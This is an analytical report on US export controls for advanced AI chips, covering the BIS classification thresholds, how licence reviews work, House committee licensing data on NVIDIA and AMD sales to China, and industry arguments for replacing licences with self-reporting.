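# Self-Reporting Instead of Export Licenses for AI Chips: The Industry Case and What Enforcement Would Lose

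## How the United States controls AI chip exports

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the servers that contain them. Its main tool is the export license, which requires the seller to describe a planned sale to the government and wait for approval before shipping. Sellers have needed licenses to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the government has since extended the requirement to more countries, chips and customers. Chipmakers and cloud companies have pressed for lighter arrangements, in which the exporter decides for itself whether a sale meets conditions in the rules and then reports it. How much the government would lose by agreeing depends on what it can see and stop under each arrangement.

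The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, is in charge of AI chip export controls. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial products that also have military uses. The EAR are based on the Export Control Reform Act, which the president signed on August 13, 2018. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the act as the permanent statutory authority for the regulations.

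The Act gives BIS considerable discretion in how it controls exports. BIS writes in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it may keep a list of controlled items, forbid unauthorized exports of them, and require "licenses or other authorizations". The phrase "other authorizations" lets BIS accept a notice, a certificate or a report instead of a license. BIS can also switch from one to another quickly, because the Act exempts its rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments.

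The controls cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends them to many chips that companies make abroad with American technology. Without this rule, many AI chips would fall outside the controls, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the leading chips of NVIDIA, the largest American designer of AI chips.

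### What, where and for whom

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) include a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and licensing policies for particular destinations, end uses and end users (Congressional Research Service, 2020). An exporter therefore has to establish what the item is, where it is going, and who will use it for what. Once an AI chip is on the list, its destination can be enough to require a license, and so can its end user or end use.

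Each entry on the list has a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Some products that meet the same performance thresholds are classified under another number, for instance because they encrypt data, and these take the suffix ".z". Classification 3A090 has a top tier of chips (3A090.a) and a less powerful tier (3A090.b). In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors, as 3A090.c. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described this change in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024).

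BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most restricted is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count reported by The Vanguard USA (2026). BIS treats Macau the same way for these chips. In October 2023, BIS extended the license requirement to groups D:1 and D:4. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among the countries affected. In November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the movement of chips to unauthorized users or uses.

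Exports that require a license can still be approved, depending on the review policy, which BIS can change without changing the requirement. In the October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) set a presumption of denial, meaning that the reviewing agencies start from a refusal, for Group D:5 and Macau, and a presumption of approval for most sales to the other groups. In January 2026 BIS adopted case-by-case review for American exporters sending NVIDIA's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. It expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

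The remaining test concerns the customer. A seller needs a license to supply a company anywhere in the world if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. This keeps a Chinese company from avoiding the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. BIS repeated the point in guidance in May 2026, which Quartz (2026) reported amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had bought chips this way. Military and weapons uses also require a license, as do sales to particular companies that BIS has named. An exporter is responsible for what it had "knowledge" of, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty.

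The newest end-use control concerns remote access, where a customer rents computing power in someone else's data center without taking possession of a chip. For years BIS advised that this service fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule now requires a license for chips going to a data center that will provide companies from Group D:5 or Macau with a large amount of computing power. It is uncertain whether the 2018 Act authorizes this requirement. The Act refers to exports and transfers of items, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), pointed out that BIS had backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one.

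### Total processing performance

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because each such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the speed printed on the chip's datasheet in TOPS or TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second). Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length puts the different speeds on one scale. For example, 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's speeds give different results,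 the highest result counts.

A chip is in the top tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test in 2023 because a buyer could otherwise have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips somewhat below these thresholds. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both tiers unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

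NVIDIA's H100 shows how the calculation works. At launch, NVIDIA (2022) listed a preliminary speed of 1,000 TFLOPS at 16 bits for the main version, which gives a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The 8-bit figure gives the same result (2,000 × 8). This is more than three times the top-tier threshold. The processor measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is nearly 20. The previous model, the A100, ran at 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits and only just qualifies, with a TPP of 4,992.

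The November 2026 rule sets its limit for remote access at 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips concerned. At 16,000 TPP per H100, the limit equals 750 H100s, and TechCrunch arrived at the same number.

NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, nearly twice the launch figure. That number assumes "sparsity", a technique that saves work by skipping zeros in the data. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as much, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. Using the full datasheet figure would wrongly put the limit at 379 chips. Half of 1,979, times 16, is about 15,830 per chip, which puts the limit at 758 chips, so the usual "about 750" is a fair rounding.

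The limit applies to the computing power that customers from Group D:5 and Macau can use at one data center or across several linked ones, regardless of the site's total size. Suppose a German company buys 5,000 H100s for a data center in Germany. Neither the destination nor the buyer triggers a license requirement. If the company plans to rent 700 of the chips to a Beijing firm that trains AI models, its only such customer, the total is 11.2 million TPP and the seller still needs no license. At 800 chips, the total is 12.8 million TPP and the seller needs one. If the data center were in Malaysia, the seller would need a license because of the destination alone. If the buyer there were an American company, the seller could file a report instead of getting that license, but the limit on remote access would still apply.

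### From license to no requirement

Between a full license and complete freedom to ship lie several intermediate arrangements. The table runs from the most prior control to the least.

| Arrangement | Who decides that the chips may ship | Can the government stop the shipment in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual license | BIS and the other reviewing agencies | Yes; nothing moves until they approve |
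| Pre-approved customer | The government approves the customer once; the exporter then decides on each order | Only by withdrawing the customer's approval |
| Notification with a waiting period | The exporter, unless BIS objects in time | Yes, until the period runs out |
| Exception with certification | The exporter, relying on its own statement or someone else's | No |
| Report after shipment | The exporter | No; the government learns of the sale later |
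| No requirement | The exporter | No, and it may never learn of the sale |

Customs officers can detain a suspect shipment under any of these arrangements. The right-hand column shows whether the arrangement itself gives the government a chance to object.

The actual rules are more complicated than the table. For example, a certificate does not always replace a government decision. Under the January 2026 policy for China, an applicant must certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delays and that the chips' total TPP will not exceed half the total it has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test at least a sample of every shipment. BIS and the other agencies still decide whether to grant the license.

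The certificates most relevant to the argument over self-reporting settle a chip's classification without a ruling from BIS. Since January 2025, a factory that makes or packages advanced chips has had to presume that they belong in the top tier of 3A090. A datasheet or statement from the chip's designer can overcome that presumption, but only if BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets BIS's criteria. BIS therefore decides in advance which designers can provide this evidence, and does not rule on the individual shipment.

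The same type of chip can also face different rules depending on its destination. In 2023 BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing exception for powerful chips that companies do not design or market for data centers. In April 2024 it split the exception in two, as Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains. For exports to Country Group D:5 and Macau, the exporter notifies BIS and waits 25 days to learn whether it may use the exception, so this notice closely resembles a quick license. For exports to Groups D:1 and D:4, the exporter needs only a written purchase order and does not have to notify BIS.

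BIS calls a preapproved customer a "validated end user". The November 2026 rule removed a version of that status for data centers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But the rule exempts transactions in the United Arab Emirates that involve only certain preapproved entities.

All the reports and notices described so far concern sales that the exporter believes to be lawful. In a voluntary self-disclosure, by contrast, a company tells BIS that it may have broken the rules and hopes for a lower penalty. The November 2026 rule involves both. Under it, a data center whose Chinese customer uses the chips only to recommend products to shoppers can self-report online and needs no license. The rule also gives BIS's view that an older control on supplying chips "for" a company from Group D:5 has always applied when such a company was the real purchaser or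 remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Holland & Knight note that BIS told companies in violation to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, so some companies now have to decide whether they have a violation to disclose.

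### The rules since October 2022

In its newest rule, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told agencies to change the term. The new term includes the existing legal definition of AI, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), so it does not limit the rule to more advanced systems.

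- October 7, 2022: BIS placed its first controls on advanced AI chips, and on computers that contain them, for export to China.
- October 2023: BIS added the density test, more countries and the ultimate-parent test.
- April 2024: BIS split its notification exception and dropped the notice for Groups D:1 and D:4.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory.
- January 15, 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license requirement with its own set of exceptions.
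- January 16, 2025: BIS told chip factories and packagers to presume that advanced chips need a license.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for H200-class chips to China.
- May 2026: BIS issued guidance that the license requirement follows Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
- November 19, 2026: BIS extended licensing to remote access and five more countries, accepted reports in place of some licenses, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

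## What a license review checks before chips ship

When an exporter applies for a license, officials can examine the sale before deciding whether to allow it. They look at the chips, the buyer and the planned use, and can compare the exporter's account with what other parts of the government know. Under self-reporting, the exporter would do most of this checking alone.

### From filing to decision

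Suppose NVIDIA wants to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company. It applies through BIS's online portal, naming the chips, the quantity, the buyer, the other companies involved and the intended use. Since January 2026, BIS has also required certifications and supporting information for chips of this class. NVIDIA must state the chip's TPP, memory speed and peak power use, and explain any change in the specifications since launch. It must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, NVIDIA must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Much of this information can come only from the buyer, so BIS is partly reviewing what the buyer says about itself.

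Under *Part 750* of the EAR, BIS considers the item and its end use, the reliability of each party to the sale, and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application they choose, but the regulations also direct BIS to decide without them where it can, so an application does not automatically get four separate reviews. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* includes the Director of National Intelligence among the officials on whom the President must rely to run the system.

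If officials doubt that a customer is genuine or trustworthy, they can ask for a pre-license check, an inquiry through government channels into who the customer is. They can also seek assurances from the customer's government about how the goods will be used. The State Department then has ten days to make the request, and BIS must issue the license within five days of receiving the assurances.

BIS has 90 calendar days from registering an application to resolve it or refer it to the President, according to BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*. Time spent on pre-license checks and foreign assurances does not count toward the 90 days. Actual waits can be much longer. NVIDIA says its H200 licenses took more than half a year, and Tom's Hardware reports that BIS has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff.

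Disagreements between departments go first to an interagency body that BIS describes in *Operating Committee (OC)*. The committee's chair considers the departments' recommendations, and the applicant can present information in person. On average, the chair decides within 14 days of the deadline for those recommendations. A department that objects to the decision has five days to appeal to the chair of a second body, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A single department can therefore send a sale to more senior officials, but it cannot veto the sale by itself. An exporter can also contest a refusal, first by answering BIS's notice that it intends to deny the application and later by appealing to the under secretary who runs the bureau.

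### Three starting points

Whether officials approve an application can depend on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse it; a presumption of denial is the reverse. In a case-by-case review, they weigh the particular sale without presuming either outcome.

The case-by-case review that BIS adopted in January 2026 is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within these limits, with a TPP of about 16,000. If an exporter neither provides the required certifications nor commits to provide them before shipping, its application faces the presumption of denial.

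The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from third countries and for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere else. On paper, Alibaba has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Hangzhou than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

### Conditions

Approval can come with conditions that apply long after the sale. For the H200, an exporter must verify that a buyer offering cloud services will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. President Trump also required the chips, which are assembled in Taiwan, to pass through the United States on their way to China. This let the government collect a 25% tariff and do a security check, as Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies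 tied to Chinese military*.

Licensing officials can set conditions for a single buyer or reduce the quantity that buyer can receive. A rule that replaces licenses with reports can also impose conditions, but they have to be the same for every sale of a given kind.

They can also negotiate, which has become controversial. Tim Teter, NVIDIA's top lawyer, told members of Congress on December 2, 2026 that the Commerce Department had shown the company its proposed H200 conditions early in the year. NVIDIA then collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance (TikTok's creator) and perhaps two other Chinese buyers, and Teter explained their position on a call with US agencies. This account comes from a congressional summary of his testimony, described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits.

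According to Boursorama's *L'avocat de Nvidia affirme que les géants chinois de la technologie*, Commerce replied that licensing agencies have long discussed proposed conditions directly with applicants, and that the result was a rigorous set of conditions that protected national security. The reply has some merit, since a condition that a buyer cannot carry out is of little use. But it addresses only talks with applicants, and here the applicant's customers proposed the edits, even though the conditions were supposed to restrain their conduct.

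### What the House committee's records show

Unlike an exporter's own check, a license review can stop a sale the exporter wants to make, use intelligence the exporter lacks, set conditions for a particular buyer, and create a government record of who sought what. Outsiders can rarely tell how well BIS does any of this, because license applications are normally confidential.

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data on chips that NVIDIA and AMD wanted to sell to Chinese companies. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026), gives 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved. The exact figures are 3,444,160 and 879,868, according to *US-Exportgenehmigungen* from the news aggregator HeadTopics.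 BIS therefore approved about 26% of the chips.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down about two-thirds of the approved chips by buyer. The last column of the table, which draws on Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, concerns the Pentagon's list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military.

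| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Approved from NVIDIA | Approved from AMD | On the Pentagon's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | Since June 2026 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | Since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | Since June 2026 |

The review stopped or shrank some very large orders. Eastland and Ford found that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested. The number 75,000 appears seven times in the table and looks like a limit on each license, although the January rule doesn't contain that number.

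HeadTopics also reports that BIS denied applications for more than 1.1 million chips, which ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. That would be more chips than BIS approved for all of China. The committee's announcement does not mention these denials, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the totals, but the presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad would make them likely. A flat ban would also have stopped a law-abiding seller, so the denials are better evidence for the value of requiring permission than for the quality of the review. The two companies may still have used such chips in Southeast Asia, because Chinese companies could rent computing power there with few restrictions until November 2026.

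The records list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped" as of May 11, 2026. Two months later, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the committee that there had been "very few shipments against licenses", the South China Morning Post reported. Deliveries then picked up, and NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before it stopped shipping them. BIS deserves little credit for the slow start because, according to Dhar, the Chinese government had allowed its companies to make few purchases.

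The delay shows what the government would have missed if sellers had reported only after shipment. In May the sellers would have had no deliveries to report, so the government would not have learned from them that Chinese companies wanted 3.4 million chips, or which intermediaries NVIDIA expected to use. It would never have received reports on sales that fell through. Advance notices would give the government more of this information.

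Licensing officials can ask their colleagues for details of an open investigation that an exporter deciding alone would normally lack. Dhar reports that in April 2026 NVIDIA applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, part of a network of companies with ties to Megaspeed. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, since 2024 over possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. When Teter asked enforcement officials about that investigation, they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share details of an open case, according to the congressional summary of his testimony. NVIDIA says it did not ship any H200s to New Century Lettall and will not.

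### Evidence that the review fell short

The four companies on the Pentagon's list account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. The timing partly excuses the approvals for three of them, because the Pentagon formally listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June, after BIS had approved the licenses. But the Pentagon had briefly added them in February before withdrawing the list, so at least one of the reviewing departments already had concerns during the period the records cover. Tencent had been on the list for about a year when BIS began approving these sales, and it received every chip it asked for.

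None of this made the approvals illegal. The Pentagon's list restricts what the Pentagon itself can buy, and a separate Commerce Department list determines which companies face special export restrictions, as HeadTopics explains. Still, a second department should bring information like a Pentagon listing to a review. Either the Defense Department did not object to Tencent, or the sale went ahead over its objection.

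The alleged front companies are harder to excuse. Many of NVIDIA's applications named Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies as firms that might install the equipment in data centers. New York Times reporters visited the two companies' offices in China, found them empty, and met people there who had never heard of either firm. Mast called both "fake companies", and his committee describes them as possible smuggling fronts. Neither firm replied to questions from CNBC, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

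It is less clear what BIS did about them. Dhar writes that the committee pointed to approvals of sales to the two firms, whereas Mast spoke of what it would mean "if BIS approved" them. If BIS did approve the sales, a pre-license check on the installers might have prevented the mistake, since the reporters found the problem by visiting the address.

The committee found that every application from NVIDIA and AMD also described the risk of diversion as low. An exporter hoping for approval is likely to write this. Officials reviewing a license can disagree with that rating, but the review adds little protection if they just accept it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* that the approvals raise the question of "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security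 review".

A BIS spokesperson answered that several agencies consult on licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. The Commerce Department added that, under the January rule, applicants had to meet significant extra security requirements to qualify for case-by-case review, as Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Both described the procedure without explaining why officials considered Tencent an acceptable buyer or saying whether anyone had checked on Maginfra.

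A low approval rate is weak evidence of careful review. Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four, so it was not "approving everything they got willy nilly". But if BIS applied a standard ceiling of 75,000 chips, it could have cut Alibaba's order by more than 90% without examining Alibaba. If HeadTopics is right, the Southeast Asian denials followed from a policy that BIS had set in advance. Baidu, BYD and Tencent got everything they requested.

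High approval rates are just as hard to interpret. In January 2023 Mike McCaul, then the committee's chairman, complained that BIS had declined less than 1% of licenses for China over a six-month period, according to ExecutiveGov's *Rep. Mike McCaul Launches Review of Commerce Agency Over Export Control Licenses* (2023). That figure covered many goods besides AI chips and left out every sale that an exporter never proposed because it expected a refusal. BIS assumed that exporters were holding back in this way when it predicted more applications under case-by-case review.

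## Why chipmakers and cloud companies prefer reporting to licensing

Chipmakers and cloud companies have complained about export licensing for years, but in their main filings and public statements since 2024, they have not asked BIS to replace licenses wholesale with self-certification or reports. They usually want milder changes, such as quicker licenses, clearer rules or a wider exception, or they want BIS to leave a sale uncontrolled. They may ask for more in private. The case for reporting therefore rests on narrower complaints, some of which are better reasons to improve the licensing office than to bypass it.

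### What the companies asked for

Intel came closest to asking for self-reporting, in its early 2024 comments on the notices exporters had to file under the Notified Advanced Computing exception. It asked BIS to drop repeat notices for similar products, issue bulk authorizations, and accept some of the information after shipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules*. The request covered only chips that could already qualify for an exception. A few months later, BIS dropped the notice for some countries, but not for China.

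AMD asked BIS to extend the same exception to software and technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024), the chip industry's main trade group, wanted more government review of these notices, including a formal interagency process and a right of appeal for exporters whose notices BIS turns down. It also asked BIS to publish a register of licenses by product type and to speed up licenses for competing products once one company has approval.

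When BIS asked whether it should restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, Microsoft suggested in its comments that the government instead require cloud providers to check who their customers are. If BIS did impose restrictions, Microsoft wanted them to cover named companies rather than whole countries. BIS did not control remote access at the time, so Microsoft was opposing a possible new requirement rather than asking BIS to lift an existing one.

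In January 2025 the industry opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, even though it offered reporting in place of some licenses. Designated cloud companies could have provided AI services abroad without a license if they met reporting requirements, as Data Center Dynamics explained. But under the version described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, SIA fire back at US export restrictions on AI GPUs*, a company could put no more than 7% of its computing capacity in any one middle-tier country. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, objected to "arbitrary constraints" on American companies, in the words of TelecomLead's *Control in AI chip sale could harm U.S. AI leadership*. Oracle also criticized the rule.

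Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* reported that the three companies' leaders pressed the new Trump administration the following month to reconsider the chip export curbs. Microsoft and Amazon objected to limits on how many chips friendly countries could buy, a separate matter from who approves each sale. By September 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council (2025) was telling Congress to give BIS enough resources to "review and enforce existing export controls" before making sweeping changes.

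| Kind of request | Who made it | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification in place of licenses generally | None of these companies or groups | – |
| Reports after shipment | Intel, early 2024 | Some advance notices under an existing exception |
| Wider exception | AMD, early 2024 | Software and technology would qualify too |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Microsoft, early 2024 | BIS would not impose a new control on remote access |
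| Better licensing | SIA, 2024; ITI, 2025 | Licenses would stay |
| Fewer or looser limits | Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, 2025 | Some countries could buy more chips |

Most formal positions on the November 2026 rule are still to come, since companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reported that NVIDIA had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States.

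### Delay and lost orders

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS points out that 62 days is well below the 90-day benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025. It processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023.

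Nearly all of the increase in average processing time since 2023 had happened by 2024, before the staff departures of 2025. Critics still tend to compare 2025 with 2023 and blame the current leadership. A letter to BIS on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) does this, and links the delays to the loss of about 20% of the staff. The official average, however, covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so one that has been waiting for two years doesn't raise the average until BIS closes it.

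Surveys of exporters suggest much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 companies in early 2026, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays. The median was 210 days for companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the others, of which there were only seven. CSIS recruited respondents through SIA, ITI and another trade group, and warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

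The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, also surveyed 31 firms. According to Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, 31% had licenses pending for one to two years. More than a third had lost at least tens of millions of dollars to delays. These surveys show that some exporters wait far beyond the legal deadline, but they are weak evidence of the typical wait.

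The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, republished as TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff. At least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licenses had left. Ten of the 12 most senior jobs in the licensing division had changed hands since the start of 2025. BIS received a 23% budget increase for 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement. Congress's auditors found that the agency had not planned its long-term staffing since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

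More licensing officers would help, but they can't fix delays that arise higher up in the bureau. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license. Current and former employees gave a similar account in WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) and attributed his insistence to fear of making a wrong decision. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that the tighter control had not caused a backlog, and pointed to the shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. CSIS calls rigorous review of sensitive exports "deeply necessary" and recommends that BIS keep to its deadlines, hire more technical experts, and let career staff decide routine cases.

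Reporting after shipment would remove the wait for a license, which is a gain when BIS would have approved the sale anyway. In fiscal 2023, BIS denied only 2% of 37,943 applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). Companies can therefore fairly argue that, for many ordinary goods, they are waiting for an approval they can predict. But BIS approved about a quarter of the AI chips that NVIDIA and AMD wanted to sell to China, so dropping the license there would change which chips ship as well as when.

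### Changing rules

Companies also complain that they cannot tell what BIS will allow. In 2025 the government restricted NVIDIA's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, then assured the company in July that it would grant licenses, but Malay Mail reported in August that BIS had not yet issued any. That September BIS extended its restrictions, with immediate effect, to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, but soon suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule that would have tied chip licensing to the amount of computing power a buyer wanted, according to Fudan University.

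The November 2026 rule came into force three days after its release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than the Bureau, with writing it. NVIDIA responded by pausing some orders from Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. One source described the pause as a stopgap until the government explains how to get licenses, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026).

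This is a strong complaint about policy, but reporting would only partly answer it. BIS can change the conditions for reporting as quickly as it can change a licensing policy. Exporters would also have to interpret unclear rules themselves and risk a penalty if they got them wrong. For example, SIA's filing says that BIS has not made clear what it means for a company to be "headquartered" in China, and that reasonable parties can disagree about when they need a license. An exporter with a license at least has a government decision on the transaction it described, which may be why SIA wanted officials to review notices more formally.

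Kate Koren, a CSIS economist who left BIS in January 2026, told WXXI News that delays also came from the leadership's uncertainty about whether to put national security or American business first. Extra staff would not resolve that uncertainty.

### Licenses as bargaining tools

The power to refuse a sale also lets a government charge for approving it. NVIDIA and the chipmaker Cerebras received licenses for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2025 on the condition of dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. The 25% tariff on H200s for China would have raised about $600 million on NVIDIA's $2.4 billion of sales in the three months to October, if it applied to the full price.

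Such deals weaken the claim that licensing is purely a security measure. They also slow licensing, because officials have to negotiate each case. Letting exporters ship and report on fixed terms would remove much of the officials' leverage, while hiring more licensing staff would not. But officials can use that leverage to get better security. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS during Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the confidential conditions for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were stricter than the country limits they replaced. Congress could also forbid officials to trade licenses for money and still keep the security review.

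### Competition from Chinese suppliers

SIA says overseas customers account for more than 80% of American chip companies' sales, and China alone accounted for 35% in 2022. The companies spend part of this revenue on research, so if they lose customers, the United States could eventually lose its technical lead. SIA also warns of "design-out", in which foreign manufacturers avoid American parts because they fear future controls, even if no current rule affects them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a similar argument about the AI Diffusion Rule, predicting that countries short of American chips would turn to China, as many had for 5G phone networks.

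The surveys seem to support this. In the Business Council's survey, 82% of companies said that foreign suppliers offered comparable alternatives to the products awaiting licenses. But the respondents included energy and healthcare companies, so the result is weak evidence about AI chips. According to the licensing records, Chinese companies still wanted 3.4 million chips from NVIDIA and AMD, which suggests that they did not regard domestic chips as full substitutes.

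NVIDIA is losing the Chinese market. The research firm Bernstein expects NVIDIA's share of AI chip sales there to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, with Huawei reaching about 50% (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Slow paperwork can explain only a small part of this decline, because the United States bans sales of NVIDIA's best chips to China and the Chinese government has steered its companies toward domestic suppliers.

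The competitiveness argument is mainly about which sales the government should allow. A Chinese buyer whose purchase is blocked will look to Huawei, whether a licensing officer or the conditions of an exception blocked it. The argument supports reporting more directly when the government wants a sale to go through, such as one to a data center in a friendly country, but the buyer might give up during a six-month wait for a license. A faster licensing office could save most of those sales too.

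### Who knows the customer

Companies deal with their customers directly, while a licensing officer usually works from a file. Microsoft's proposal for checks by cloud providers relies on this advantage, and BIS's figures offer some evidence of it. In fiscal 2025 the bureau completed only 54 pre-license checks worldwide, roughly one for every 560 applications it processes in a year. More staff could increase the number of checks.

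But trade groups have also said that exporters can find out little about their customers. The US-China Business Council told BIS in early 2024 that checking where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered would cost a lot and was "unlikely to catch restricted entities". It wanted BIS to publish a list of such companies. SIA asked whether exporters would need a certificate from every customer, and how often they would have to renew it. Exporters that need the government to identify their customers are poorly placed to take over its license review.

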